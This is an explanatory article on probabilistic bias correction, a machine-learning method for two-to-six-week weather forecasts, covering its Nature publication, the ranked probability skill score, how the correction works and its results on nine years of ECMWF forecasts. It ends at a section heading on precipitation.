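# Probabilistic bias correction for two-to-six-week weather forecasts: measured skill and the AI Weather Quest win

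## Forecasts two to six weeks ahead and how their skill is measured

Probabilistic bias correction (PBC) is a machine-learning method for improving weather forecasts two to six weeks ahead, a range that meteorologists call subseasonal. It corrects the output of an existing weather model rather than simulating the atmosphere itself. PBC compares the probabilities that the model gave in past years with the weather that followed, estimates the recurring errors, and adjusts the model's new probabilities to remove them. Subseasonal forecasts lie between the daily forecast, which is useful for up to about two weeks, and the seasonal outlook for the coming months. Farmers, energy companies, water managers and emergency planners make many decisions two to six weeks ahead, but forecasts for this range have long been weak.

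Thirteen researchers published probabilistic bias correction (PBC) in *Nature* in October 2026. The lead authors are Hannah Guan, a Harvard undergraduate, and Soukayna Mouatadid, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Toronto. Their co-authors include researchers at Microsoft, MIT and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the intergovernmental organisation that runs the leading physics-based model for forecasts two to six weeks ahead. Winn (2026) wrote in MIT's 14 October announcement, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, that PBC had "doubled forecasting accuracy" when applied to a "gold-standard" model, that its forecasts "for the first time beat climatologic averages" at that range, and that it had placed first in an international competition.

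Press coverage made stronger claims. On the same day, Paul (2026) wrote in the Popular Science article *New weather model may finally offer a reliable six-week forecast* that the method challenges 50 years of chaos theory. Gizmodo credited AI with better warnings of extreme weather "Up to 6 Weeks Out" in a headline that MIT News reproduced in *Forget the 10-Day Forecast*.

These phrases are hard to assess without more detail. "Doubled" needs a starting value and a named model, and accounts differ on the model. Winn referred only to a gold-standard model. *AI Weather Quest*, the web page of MicroEnsemble, the group that entered the competition, refers to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts after routine correction. The researchers' revised manuscript refers to ECMWF's AI model. "Six weeks" also needs clarifying, because the main tests cover days 19–25 after a centre issues its forecast (week 3)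 and days 26–32 (week 4). "Accuracy" here means a particular score, which is close to zero even for good subseasonal forecasts, so a large relative gain can be a small absolute one.

### How the paper reached *Nature*

The headline figures changed before publication. An earlier version, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, went to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract reported gains over ECMWF's physics-based model of 70–80% for precipitation and more than 200% for temperature and sea-level pressure. The researchers posted a manuscript in April 2026 and had revised it by September. The revised abstract omits those figures. It instead reports that PBC doubles the AI model's skill, which the researchers call "modest", and improves on ECMWF's routinely corrected forecasts for 91% of pressure targets, 92% of temperature targets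 and 98% of precipitation targets. These last three percentages show how widely PBC improves the forecasts, but not by how much.

The list of authors also grew. In May 2026, Mouatadid, Weyn and colleagues (2026) presented the work to the European Geosciences Union in Vienna. Their conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, has the same title as the earlier version and ten authors, none of them at ECMWF. The *Nature* paper has three more: Jeremy Berman of the data company DTN, and Jakob Schloer and Joshua Talib of ECMWF. Schloer is the first author of ECMWF's paper on its subseasonal AI model, one of the models that PBC corrects. Talib helps to lead the competition that the method won.

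### Why forecasts lose skill after two weeks

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Because observations are imperfect, the estimate contains small errors. These grow as the calculation proceeds, until two forecasts that began almost alike describe quite different weather. Edward Lorenz, the MIT meteorologist who founded chaos theory, put the limit on such forecasts at roughly two weeks.

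Some information lasts longer in slowly changing parts of the climate system, such as the ocean and the land surface, and this helps seasonal forecasts. But in the subseasonal range their influence is still weak, and most of the information in the starting state is gone after about two weeks, as ECMWF explained in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). Meteorologists nickname this range the "predictability desert".

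Weather two to six weeks ahead is more predictable in some places and weeks than in others. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, list the main sources of this predictability: sea surface temperatures, the memory of the land surface, and two large atmospheric events. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of cloud and rain that travels eastward around the tropics over one to two months. The other is the sudden stratospheric warming, an abrupt warming high above the pole that disrupts the winds there and can alter the weather below for weeks. Forecasters call the more predictable periods that such events create windows of opportunity. Because these events occur only a few times a year, a single year has too few of them for a firm estimate of skill.

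Judah Cohen, an MIT climatologist and co-author of the paper, told Winn that Lorenz's limit may have discouraged people from trying longer ranges. Cohen never entirely believed in the limit, reasoning that the atmosphere keeps returning to the same favoured patterns and that one pattern helps to predict the next. That is an argument for looking beyond two weeks. Lorenz's limit concerns which weather occurs on which day. A subseasonal forecast gives the odds that a whole week will be warmer, wetter or stormier than usual, and those odds can shift a little even when nobody can predict the weather on any particular day. The Popular Science subheading was therefore wrong to present PBC as a refutation of chaos theory.

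ECMWF's outlook for Christmas 2026 is a typical forecast at this range. Its AI model started from conditions on 29 November, and its forecast for 21–28 December leaned about 1 °C milder than average over most of Europe. ECMWF cautioned that week 4 forecasts are generally highly uncertain and that the map's colours indicate "a shift in likelihood relative to climatology, rather than a precise forecast".

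### Dynamical models, AI models and ensembles

A dynamical model computes future weather from the physics of the atmosphere and ocean. It divides the globe into cells, applies the equations of motion, heat and moisture to each, and moves forward in short time steps. ECMWF's dynamical model is the Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS.

A single run is of little use once the starting errors have grown, so ECMWF makes many runs, which are the members of an ensemble. According to ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal range forecasts*, it currently makes one control run and 100 others each day. The others have slightly altered starting conditions and model physics, to reflect uncertainty in the observations and the model. If 35 of the 101 members produce an unusually warm week in Kenya, the simplest forecast gives that outcome a probability of about 35%. Until June 2023, the ensemble had 51 members and ran twice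 a week. ECMWF notes that the larger ensemble gives more credibility to low-probability outcomes, where a count of two or three members out of 50 could easily be luck.

An AI model is a neural network that has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and it contains no equations of physics. It usually learns from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a weather model to give values at every point on a global grid. The researchers also score forecasts against ERA5.

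AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model for subseasonal ranges, reaches week 6 by forecasting one day at a time. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere, the state 24 hours earlier and a set of random numbers, and outputs the change over the next 24 hours. The result becomes input for the following day, and about 42 steps lead to the end of week 6. Repeating the forecast with different random numbers produces the members of an ensemble. Schloer and colleagues estimate that one 46-day run of AIFS-SUBS uses about 200 times less energy than a run of the IFS, although the comparison somewhat favors AIFS-SUBS because the IFS has a finer grid and 137 vertical levels, compared with 18.

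By July 2026, Schloer and colleagues had found that the AI model AIFS-SUBS matches the dynamical IFS in probabilistic skill from week 2 to week 6, with smaller systematic errors. Winn's statement that AI models are "even worse than dynamical models at longer time ranges" was a fair description of the field for some years before this finding. By early December, ECMWF was running AIFS-SUBS experimentally every day in real time, with public charts.

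ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on subseasonal and seasonal prediction distinguishes AI methods that work in tandem with physics-based models from those that forecast on their own. PBC belongs to the first group, except that the model it corrects may itself be an AI model.

### Climatology and the five categories

The baseline a forecast must beat is climatology, which gives each outcome its long-run frequency, regardless of the current state of the atmosphere. Anyone with a historical record can produce it.

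The researchers sort weekly weather into quintiles, five categories that each held a fifth of the past observations for that place and time of year. They calculate the limits between quintiles from ERA5 data on a grid with a spacing of 1.5 degrees, about 165 kilometres at the equator. For each grid cell, they take the weekly values for the same date and for two and four days on either side of it in each of the previous 20 years, then find the points that divide these 100 values into fifths. A forecast based on climatology gives each quintile a probability of 20%.

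They do this for three quantities: the week's average temperature two metres above the ground, its total precipitation, and its average air pressure at sea level. Temperature and precipitation count only over land, and precipitation only where it normally rains enough for the categories to be meaningful. In a warming climate, temperatures in the warmest fifth of the past 20 years occur in more than one week in five, so a temperature forecast can beat climatology a little just by including the warming trend.

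### Raw and debiased ECMWF

Forecast models make systematic errors, known as bias. A model may be too cold over Siberia in winter or produce rain too often in the tropics, and the error changes as the forecast goes on. ECMWF warns in its *SEAS5 user guide* (2017), written for the seasonal model, that these biases can be as large as the normal variation from one year to the next. A forecast of a cold season may therefore reflect only the model's cold bias.

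A hindcast is a forecast for a past date, made with the current model from the conditions of that time. A long series of hindcasts shows how the model usually behaves. ECMWF produces hindcasts for the previous 20 years, each with 11 ensemble members, and builds a "model climate" from them. *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* describes this model climate as the background against which ECMWF's forecast charts show anomalies.

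There are two ways to calculate probabilities from the same ensemble, and PBC's results depend a good deal on which one is used for comparison.

For raw ECMWF, the researchers calculate the fraction of members that fall below each observed quintile limit. For debiased ECMWF, they use limits from the model's own hindcasts instead. They calculate each of these limits from 1,980 hindcast values, taken from nine dates around the target date in each of 20 years, with 11 members per date. This follows ECMWF's routine correction.

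Suppose the coldest fifth of past weeks at some place were below 0 °C, and the model runs 1 °C too cold there, so the coldest fifth of its hindcasts are below −1 °C. In a new forecast, 30 of the 101 members are below 0 °C, and 20 of those are below −1 °C. Raw ECMWF gives a cold week a probability of about 30%. Debiased ECMWF gives it about 20%, so a cold week is no more likely than usual after correcting for the model's bias.

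This kind of debiasing removes a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. It does not ensure that events given a 40% probability happen 40% of the time, and an ensemble whose members are too similar will still give overconfident probabilities. Researchers who want to show that a new correction is useful should compare it with debiased ECMWF forecasts, because raw ECMWF forecasts are easier to beat and forecasters with access to the hindcasts have little reason to use them.

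### The ranked probability skill score

The researchers and the competition both use the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). It is calculated from the ranked probability score (RPS), which measures the error of one forecast for one place and one week.

Let F₁ be the forecast probability that the week falls in the bottom quintile, F₂ the probability that it falls in the bottom two, and so on up to F₄. After the week is over, O₁ to O₄ record the outcome: each is 1 if the observed value lay below that limit and 0 if it did not. Then

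RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)² + (F₄ − O₄)²

A fifth term would always be zero, because every week falls in one of the five quintiles. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecast scores 0. Because the probabilities are cumulative, starting from the lowest quintile, a forecast that favours the top quintile is penalised less when the fourth quintile occurs than when the first occurs.

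The skill score compares the forecast with climatology on the same weeks and places:

RPSS = 1 − (sum of the forecast's RPS) ÷ (sum of climatology's RPS)

A score of 1 is perfect, 0 equals climatology, and a negative score is worse than climatology. For a global score, the sums run over all dates and grid cells, with each cell weighted by the cosine of its latitude because cells of a fixed width in degrees shrink towards the poles.

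A forecast that leans warm might give the five quintiles, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. The cumulative probabilities are then 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70. If the warmest quintile occurs, all four values of O are 0, and the RPS is 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.45² + 0.70² = 0.765. Climatology's cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which give an RPS of 1.2, so the forecast's RPSS is 1 − 0.765/1.2, or 0.36. If the coldest quintile occurs, all four values of O are 1. The forecast's RPS is then 1.765, climatology's is again 1.2, and the RPSS is −0.47.

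| Quintile that occurs | Forecast probability | Forecast's RPS | Climatology's RPS | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 10% | 1.765 | 1.2 | −0.47 |
| Second | 15% | 0.965 | 0.6 | −0.61 |
| Middle | 20% | 0.465 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| Fourth | 25% | 0.365 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Warmest | 30% | 0.765 | 1.2 | 0.36 |

Suppose the forecast probabilities are exactly right, so that over many such weeks the coldest quintile occurs 10% of the time, the warmest 30%, and the others as often as forecast. Weighting each row by its probability gives an average RPS of 0.735 for the forecast and 0.80 for climatology. The long-run RPSS is the difference, 0.065, divided by 0.80, or about 0.08.

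A forecast that makes the warmest quintile three times as likely as the coldest, and whose probabilities are exactly right, scores 0.08. For most subseasonal forecasts, such a large difference in probability isn't justified. A forecast with quintile probabilities of 14, 17, 20, 23 and 26%, again exactly right, scores about 0.03. Scores from 0.03 to 0.10 are therefore normal at this lead time and don't indicate a badly built model. A score near 1 would require near-certainty about the correct category for every week and location.

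A score of 0.03 means that the forecast's squared probability error is 97% of climatology's, not that the forecast is right 3% of the time or 3% more often. Doubling the skill score from 0.03 to 0.06 reduces the error from 97% of climatology's to 94%.

Percentage changes in such small numbers vary widely. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is a gain of 200%, while a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a gain of 40%, though both remove the same amount of error. The figures of 70–80% and over 200% in the conference version are therefore hard to interpret without the scores themselves.

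A single week can show almost nothing about whether a subseasonal forecast is good. The forecast in the table has perfect probabilities, yet it does worse than climatology whenever one of the three lower quintiles occurs, which is 45% of the time.

### How existing models score

Before the competition opened, Talib and other ECMWF staff scored six national and international dynamical systems on forecasts from July 2024 to June 2025. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that only two of the six, ECMWF's and Canada's, consistently beat climatology at weeks 3 and 4. The other four scored below it. Skill fell from week 3 to week 4 for all variables, and precipitation was the hardest to predict. For temperature, ECMWF's model did better in the tropics than at middle and high latitudes.

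Two systems had thus beaten climatology over most of a year, at the same lead times where the researchers tested PBC, before anyone entered PBC in a competition. Winn's "for the first time" can't be right as it stands. A narrower claim may be true, for instance about weeks 5 and 6 or about every region at once, but the announcement contains no explicit claim of that kind.

The score penalizes wrong confidence and bias in the same way, which helps explain why four professional systems lost to a table of historical frequencies. If the true odds in the example were 20% for every quintile, the forecast of 10 to 30% would score −0.08 in the long run, exactly as far below zero as it would have been above zero if its odds had been right.

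Ensemble size also affects the score. If nothing is predictable and the members fall into the five quintiles at random, the shares will scatter around 20% by chance, and this scatter counts as error. The expected RPSS is then minus one divided by the number of members: −0.01 for 100 members, −0.02 for 50, and −0.09 for the 11 members of an ECMWF hindcast. That last loss is about as large as the gain from a very good subseasonal forecast. Talib and colleagues found this effect in practice. When they adjusted the scores for ensemble size, the Korean and Japanese systems rose above climatology for temperature and pressure, though most systems remained below it for precipitation. The competition makes no such adjustment, so sampling noise lowers an ensemble's score.

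Talib and colleagues scored forecasts against a near-real-time version of ERA5, which ECMWF makes with its own model, and they caution that this may favour systems built like ECMWF's. Any such advantage would extend to PBC when it corrects ECMWF's forecasts, but it would not explain a gain of PBC over debiased ECMWF, since both start from the same ensemble.

### The kinds of evidence for PBC

The researchers offer four kinds of evidence, and these differ in what they can establish.

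Component tests run the parts of the correction on the same forecasts, alone and together. Comparing the results helps determine which parts produce an improvement and whether the method needs all of them.

Most of the numbers come from tests on past forecasts. The largest set takes ECMWF's forecasts for Mondays and Fridays from 2016 to 2024 and compares raw ECMWF, debiased ECMWF and PBC with ERA5. For each date, the method learned only from observations available to a forecaster at the time. With more than 900 target dates, luck in single weeks largely averages out, and the nine years include a fair number of stratospheric warmings and Madden–Julian episodes. As in all tests on the past, the people who designed the method could already know the outcomes and may have made choices that happen to suit those years.

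Event studies, which cover particular floods and one cold spell in the eastern United States, come closest to what emergency planners care about. But a single success is weak evidence, because a perfect forecast often scores worse than climatology and a good one can easily score better by chance. The collection of more than 2,400 floods therefore deserves more weight than the cold spell.

The last kind is the AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's real-time competition. Teams submit their forecasts before the weather happens, so they cannot tune their methods to the outcome, and they all forecast the same weeks under the same rules. But a season lasts only 13 weeks and includes few of the events that make subseasonal weather predictable, so a team's rank in one season could depend partly on which of those events occurred.

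## How the correction works and which parts of it add skill

PBC consists of two corrections, Debias++ and Persistence++, which run independently on the same ensemble. Debias++ subtracts the model's average past error from its probabilities. Persistence++ is a linear regression that combines the model's forecast with recent weather and climatology. PBC then repairs any impossible probabilities in both results and averages them. *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes both corrections as machine learning, but neither is a neural network, and a person could do the calculations for one grid cell by hand.

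Both corrections treat each grid cell separately. The correction for a cell in Kenya uses no information about sea temperatures in the Indian Ocean beyond what the model's forecast for that cell already reflects. PBC therefore can't find new sources of predictability elsewhere in the climate system. Any skill it adds must come from better use of the model's forecast, or from past and recent weather in the same place.

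### From an ensemble to probabilities

For each grid cell, PBC first counts the ensemble members below each quintile limit to get the cumulative probabilities F₁ to F₄ used in the RPSS. It does the same for the model's past forecasts and hindcasts, and pairs each result with the observed outcome. In the formulas below, F(k) is the probability at limit k and O(k) is the outcome, 1 or 0 as in the RPS.

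Debias++ always uses the observed limits, as raw ECMWF does. Persistence++ uses them only for ECMWF's precipitation and for all forecasts from PoET, a neural network that corrects the members of ECMWF's ensemble. Otherwise it uses limits from the model's own hindcasts. Its starting probabilities for ECMWF's temperature and pressure therefore already contain the routine correction, which affects how to interpret the tests of the separate parts.

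### Debias++

Debias++ compares the model's average past probability for a limit with how often the weather really fell below it:

corrected F(k) = F(k) − [average past F(k) − average past O(k)]

Suppose ECMWF gives a 0.30 probability that a week will be in the driest fifth. In past forecasts for that place and season, it gave this outcome an average probability of 0.28, but such weeks occurred only 20% of the time. The bias is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, and the corrected probability is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. The original forecast was 0.10 above the observed frequency, and most of that difference was bias. Debias++ sets corrected values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

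The averages cover the past 20 years but include only dates near the same time of year, since a model's errors in January may not resemble its errors in July. Debias++ uses a window of 14, 28 or 35 days on either side of the date, whichever would have given the lowest average RPS over the preceding three years.

A narrow window follows the seasons more closely, but it contains fewer weeks and so gives a noisier estimate of the bias. Over 20 years, a window of 14 days on either side contains about 80 separate weeks, and one of 35 days about 200. If those weeks were independent and the model's forecasts stayed close to climatology, chance variation in the observed frequencies would lower RPSS by about 1/80 (0.013) with the narrow window and 1/200 (0.005) with the wide one. Sampling noise lowers the scores of small ensembles in the same way. A bias of 0.08 at all four limits lowers RPSS by about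 0.03, so correcting it is worthwhile with either window. A bias of 0.02 lowers it by only 0.002, and trying to remove it could easily lower the score further.

Debias++ makes a separate correction at each limit, so it can change the shape of the distribution as well as shift it. If the model has too few members in both outer quintiles on average, Debias++ can raise the probabilities of both. But for a given limit and time of year, it subtracts the same amount from every forecast. With a bias of 0.08, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.50 become 0.02 and 0.42, which are still 0.40 apart. If a model's probabilities vary too much from week to week but are right on average, its bias is zero by this measure, so Debias++ does not correct it.

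### Persistence++

Persistence++ can reduce such swings. For each grid cell and each limit, it fits an ordinary least-squares regression to past forecasts and outcomes:

predicted O(k) = b₀ + b₁ × climatology + b₂ × latest week + b₃ × earlier week + b₄ × model forecast

The constant b₀ is the intercept, and b₁ to b₄ are the weights of the inputs. Climatology is the share of the previous 20 years in which the weather on the same calendar date fell below the limit. For the lowest limit, this share can differ from 20% because each of those years has its own limits, which come from the 20 years before it. In a warming region, fewer than a fifth of past weeks therefore fall into the coldest category, and Persistence++ can use this to allow for the trend.

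The other two observations, called lagged observations, are each 1 or 0, depending on whether that week's weather was below the limit. One covers the most recent complete week before the forecast. The other covers a week about two and a half weeks earlier for a week 3 forecast, and about three and a half weeks earlier for a week 4 forecast. They let the regression learn whether a dry spell at that place tends to last or return.

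This example uses the same forecast of a dry week. The latest week was also in the driest fifth, but the earlier week was not. The weights in this table are invented for illustration.

| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 20-year climatology | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Latest complete week | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Earlier week | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
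| ECMWF's forecast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Corrected probability | | | 0.26 |

Had the latest week not been dry, the result would have been 0.20, no different from the long-run frequency.

The weight of 0.50 on ECMWF's forecast halves the effect of any change in it. This can raise the score when the forecast is overconfident. The forecast in the earlier RPSS example gave the coldest quintile a probability of 10% and the warmest 30%, and it scored 0.08 when those probabilities were correct. If the true probabilities depart from climatology only half as much, ranging from 15% to 25%, the same forecast scores 0 in the long run. Halving its departures from climatology raises the score to 0.02. An overconfident model can thus contain real information about the coming weeks and still score no better than climatology, and a regression can recover some of that skill without any new information about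 the weather.

Least squares suits this regression because the RPS is a sum of squared differences between F(k) and O(k). The weights that minimise the regression's error at a limit also minimise that limit's part of the RPS over the past dates, but they may not do so for future dates.

Unlike Debias++, Persistence++ fits one set of weights to all available past dates, whatever the season, so it has far more data for each estimate. However, it can miss a bias that appears only in spring. The two corrections have somewhat opposite weaknesses, so there is reason to expect their average to do well.

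The ECMWF hindcasts used for training have only 11 members, so a probability from one hindcast is a multiple of 1/11 and contains a lot of sampling noise. Regression gives noisy inputs less weight, so Persistence++ may give somewhat too little weight to new forecasts, which have 101 members and are less noisy.

### Repairing impossible probabilities and taking the average

Both corrections handle each limit separately, so the corrected probabilities for different limits can be inconsistent. Suppose the corrected values of F₁ to F₄ are 0.22, 0.46, 0.44 and 0.75. The week would then have a 46% chance of falling in the bottom two quintiles but only a 44% chance of falling in the bottom three, which is impossible because it implies a probability of −2% for the middle quintile.

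PBC repairs this with isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the original in squared distance. Here it replaces 0.46 and 0.44 with 0.45 and 0.45, so the middle quintile gets a probability of zero. Statisticians call this adjustment a projection onto the set of valid distributions.

Guan and colleagues point out that the projection can only improve the score, whatever the weather does. If the middle quintile occurs, O₂ is 0 and O₃ is 1, and the projection lowers the sum of the two terms from 0.5252 to 0.5050. For any other outcome, it lowers the RPS by 0.0002.

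The general proof is geometric. The possible outcomes are all sequences of zeros followed by ones, so every outcome is itself a sequence that never decreases. The set of such sequences is convex, which means that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Moving from a point outside a convex set to the nearest point inside it brings one closer to every point in the set, including whichever outcome occurs. If F is the original forecast, P the projected one and O the outcome, then

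distance²(F, O) ≥ distance²(F, P) + distance²(P, O)

The RPS is the squared distance from forecast to outcome, so the score improves by at least the square of the distance the forecast moved. The gain can be very small when the contradictions are small.

Finally, PBC averages the two projected forecasts with equal weight. In the example of a dry week, Debias++ gives 0.22 and Persistence++ gives 0.26, so the final probability is 0.24. For two forecasts A and B of the same outcome O,

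((A + B)/2 − O)² = half of [(A − O)² + (B − O)²] − (A − B)²/4

The average of the two corrected forecasts always scores at least as well as the mean of their scores, and its advantage grows as the forecasts differ more. It may still score worse than the better forecast, so tests are needed to show whether averaging is preferable to picking one correction.

### Daily retraining, computing cost and code

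Guan and colleagues retrain PBC for each day's forecast, using only the observations that were complete by the issue date. For a forecast issued on Thursday 7 January 2021, for example, week 3 began on Monday 25 January, and the latest week that Persistence++ could use ran from 31 December to 6 January. Weather from 7 January onward could not influence the correction, even though the researchers ran the test years later and had the whole record.

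This rule prevents the common mistake of estimating a model's bias from a period that includes the past weeks used for testing. Hindsight could still have influenced design choices such as the 20-year limit, the three windows and the equal weights of the average.

Retraining also lets PBC adapt to model upgrades. When ECMWF upgrades its model, it makes hindcasts with the new version, and PBC can learn the new errors from those. The conference abstract *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"* calls the method "model-agnostic", meaning that it needs a model's past and present forecasts but no access to the model's code.

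The corrections take little computation. A global grid of 1.5 degrees has 29,040 cells, so Persistence++ has about 580,000 weights and intercepts for pressure at one lead time. It fits them in separate regressions of five parameters each. The version of PoET in these tests has about 27 million parameters, which its developers must train together. Guan and colleagues call PBC "lightweight" and say it takes less computation than running a large ensemble, but they report no run times.

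The hindcasts require much more computing. ECMWF's take 220 model runs for each start date, 11 for each of 20 years, compared with 101 for the forecast. To apply PBC to the AI model AIFS-SUBS, the researchers had to generate ten hindcast members for each of 20 years, or 200 runs for every 100-member forecast. A centre that already makes hindcasts for its routine correction can add PBC with almost no extra computing. A centre without them would have to do most of the computing before it could use PBC, although an AI model needs far less computing for those runs.

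The researchers have published open-source code for PBC and their experiments on GitHub. Code for PoET and for training AIFS-SUBS is also public, as are ERA5 and ECMWF's archive of subseasonal forecasts. Other groups can therefore repeat the tests on past forecasts or try PBC on a different model.

### Adaptive bias correction, the forerunner

Five of the researchers had built an earlier correction with a similar structure. *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Communications*, June 2023) introduced this method, called ABC, which corrects a single forecast value such as a temperature in degrees. In tests on two-week average temperature and two-week total precipitation in the contiguous United States, ABC improved on the routinely corrected forecasts from ECMWF and the main US model.

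ABC takes the equal-weighted average of three corrections:

- Dynamical++ adds the average past observation and subtracts the average past forecast, as Debias++ later did with probabilities. It chooses its window by recent performance, and can also average forecasts from up to 42 successive issue dates.
- Climatology++ ignores the dynamical model and gives the historical mean or median for that time of year, again with a window that depends on recent performance.
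- Persistence++ is a regression on the model's forecast, climatology and two lagged observations, with real temperatures or rainfall amounts in place of zeros and ones.

A single value can't express how likely a flood or a cold spell is, so after training ABC on the ensemble mean, Mouatadid and colleagues shifted every ensemble member by the resulting correction. With ECMWF's 51 members, this gave 51 values from Dynamical++, 51 from Persistence++ and one from Climatology++. They calculated the probabilities from all 103 values.

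Such a shift does not change the ensemble's spread. If the members range from 10 to 14 °C and the model runs 1 °C too cold, the corrected members range from 11 to 15 °C. If a 4-degree range is too narrow, it is still too narrow in each set of shifted members. Mouatadid and colleagues wrote that the ideal would be a method that "directly optimizes a probabilistic skill metric", and PBC is an attempt at one. It corrects the probability at each limit, and it has no separate Climatology++ because climatology enters through the regression.

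After the move to probabilities, Debias++ kept a setting for averaging over issue dates, but Guan and colleagues fixed it at one date in all the tests, so PBC corrected only the newest forecast.

### Tests of the separate parts

Guan and colleagues ran Debias++ and Persistence++ separately on ECMWF's forecasts for 2016–2024 and compared them with raw ECMWF, debiased ECMWF and the full method. They scored three weather variables at two lead times, for a total of six targets.

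Each correction alone beat raw ECMWF, the easier baseline, on all six. Guan and colleagues report that the average of the two corrections made robust gains over debiased ECMWF.

Persistence++ alone could do worse than debiased ECMWF, even for temperature and pressure, where it starts from the debiased probabilities. For those two variables, it can't do worse on its training data, because it could reproduce the debiased probabilities exactly by giving the model's forecast a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. It could still do worse on new dates if the model's errors change with the season or between versions, or if the regression has fitted noise. Averaging with Debias++ halves the effect of any such mistake on the final probability.

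The tests on PoET cover only 2024, with 104 target dates for week 3 and 107 for week 4. PoET is harder to improve than raw ECMWF because its neural network has already corrected the ensemble and made it more skilful. PBC still improved it on all six targets, and Guan and colleagues credit the improvement to Debias++, Persistence++ and their average. This is good evidence that PoET leaves errors that a simple method can correct. However, one year is a short test, and its weeks share slow influences such as sea surface temperatures, so there are fewer independent cases than dates.

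Every version in these tests starts from the same ensemble and is scored against the same weather, so any difference in score must come from the difference in calculation. The tests can't determine how much of the gain belongs to Debias++ and how much to Persistence++, because both remove some of the same average bias. For example, if each raised the score by 0.03 alone and the two together raised it by 0.035, Debias++ would appear to contribute 0.03 if it were added first and 0.005 if it were added second.

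The tests also don't show which input makes Persistence++ work. It may owe much of its skill to the smaller weight it gives an overconfident model, although its name suggests that recent weather matters most. Testing a version without the two lagged observations would help settle this, as would testing a plain regression that only pulls the model's probabilities toward climatology. Guan and colleagues list neither among their baselines. Until someone tries them, it is unclear how much of PBC's complexity is necessary.

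PBC does not identify the physical causes of the errors it corrects. It can learn that a model forecasts dry weeks too often in some region, but not whether the fault lies in the model's clouds, soil moisture or ocean. Mouatadid and colleagues went a little further with ABC. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to relate ABC's advantage over debiased ECMWF to the state of the climate when each forecast began. For US precipitation in weeks 3 and 4, large-scale pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere and the position of the Madden–Julian Oscillation were among the most important conditions. An advantage over debiased ECMWF did not always mean that ABC's forecast was good. In the case where the oscillation mattered most, from September 2019, ABC did better because it avoided an exceptionally poor forecast by debiased ECMWF.

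## Tests on nine years of ECMWF's physics-based forecasts

The largest test of PBC uses nine years of forecasts from ECMWF's dynamical ensemble. PBC scored higher than debiased ECMWF for temperature, precipitation and sea-level pressure in both week 3 and week 4. For temperature and pressure, the gains in RPSS were only about 0.02 to 0.03, but debiased ECMWF itself scored only 0.06 to 0.11.

### Test dates and significance tests

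Guan and colleagues tested every week from 2016 to 2024 that began on a Monday or a Friday, except one that began on 29 February. This gave 939 target dates, spread almost evenly over the four seasons. They used these weekdays because, until June 2023, ECMWF issued this ensemble only on Mondays and Thursdays. Week 3 starts 18 days after a forecast is issued, which is a Friday for a Monday forecast and a Monday for a Thursday forecast.

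Neighbouring dates are not independent, because a week that starts on a Monday shares three days with the week that starts the following Friday. A method that does well on one date will therefore often do well on the next.

The researchers used a block bootstrap to estimate how much PBC's improvement depends on which dates happened to be in the test. They drew runs of consecutive dates at random from the record until they had a new set of the same size, calculated the improvement on that set, and repeated the procedure 5,000 times to see how much the results varied. Keeping the runs together preserves the resemblance between neighbouring dates. The tests are also paired, with PBC and the baseline scored on the same weeks, so an unusually hard week counts against both.

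The April version described only an ordinary bootstrap, which treats the dates as independent and usually makes results look more certain than they are. The revision is therefore an improvement, but resampling cannot add events that the nine years lack. For example, those years contain only a few episodes of El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cold phases of the tropical Pacific that influence weather in much of the world.

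### Scores against raw and debiased ECMWF

The ranges in this table cover the two lead times. The last two columns compare PBC with debiased ECMWF.

| Variable | Raw ECMWF | Debiased ECMWF | PBC's gain | Grid cells improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0 | 0.07–0.10 | 26–37% | 91–92% |
| Pressure | Below 0 | 0.06–0.11 | 16–32% | 89–91% |
| Precipitation | 0.023 | Near 0 | From near 0 to positive | 98% |

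For temperature and pressure, PBC turned the negative scores of ECMWF's raw forecasts into positive ones. Routine debiasing does that too, so comparing PBC with the debiased forecasts is more informative.

If the larger percentages belong to the lower starting scores, PBC scored about 0.13 and 0.10 for temperature in weeks 3 and 4, and about 0.13 and 0.08 for pressure. The absolute gain is then about 0.026 for temperature and 0.02 for pressure in both weeks. Debiased ECMWF's temperature forecasts had 90–93% of climatology's squared probability error, and PBC's had about 87–90%.

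PBC's temperature forecasts for week 4 scored nearly as well as debiased ECMWF's for week 3, so the correction added almost a week of lead time. For pressure, it recovered about two fifths of the skill that debiased ECMWF lost between weeks 3 and 4.

The averaging method makes little difference. The April version averaged the scores for each date instead of pooling the errors across dates, and its gains were 26–38% for temperature and 16–33% for pressure.

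*Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, the conference version, reports gains of 70–80% for precipitation and over 200% for temperature and pressure. Those figures don't match the nine-year test against either baseline. In that test, correction tripled raw ECMWF's precipitation score, a gain of about 200%. Raw ECMWF's temperature and pressure scores were negative, so percentage gains over them aren't meaningful.

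### Precipitation and dry places

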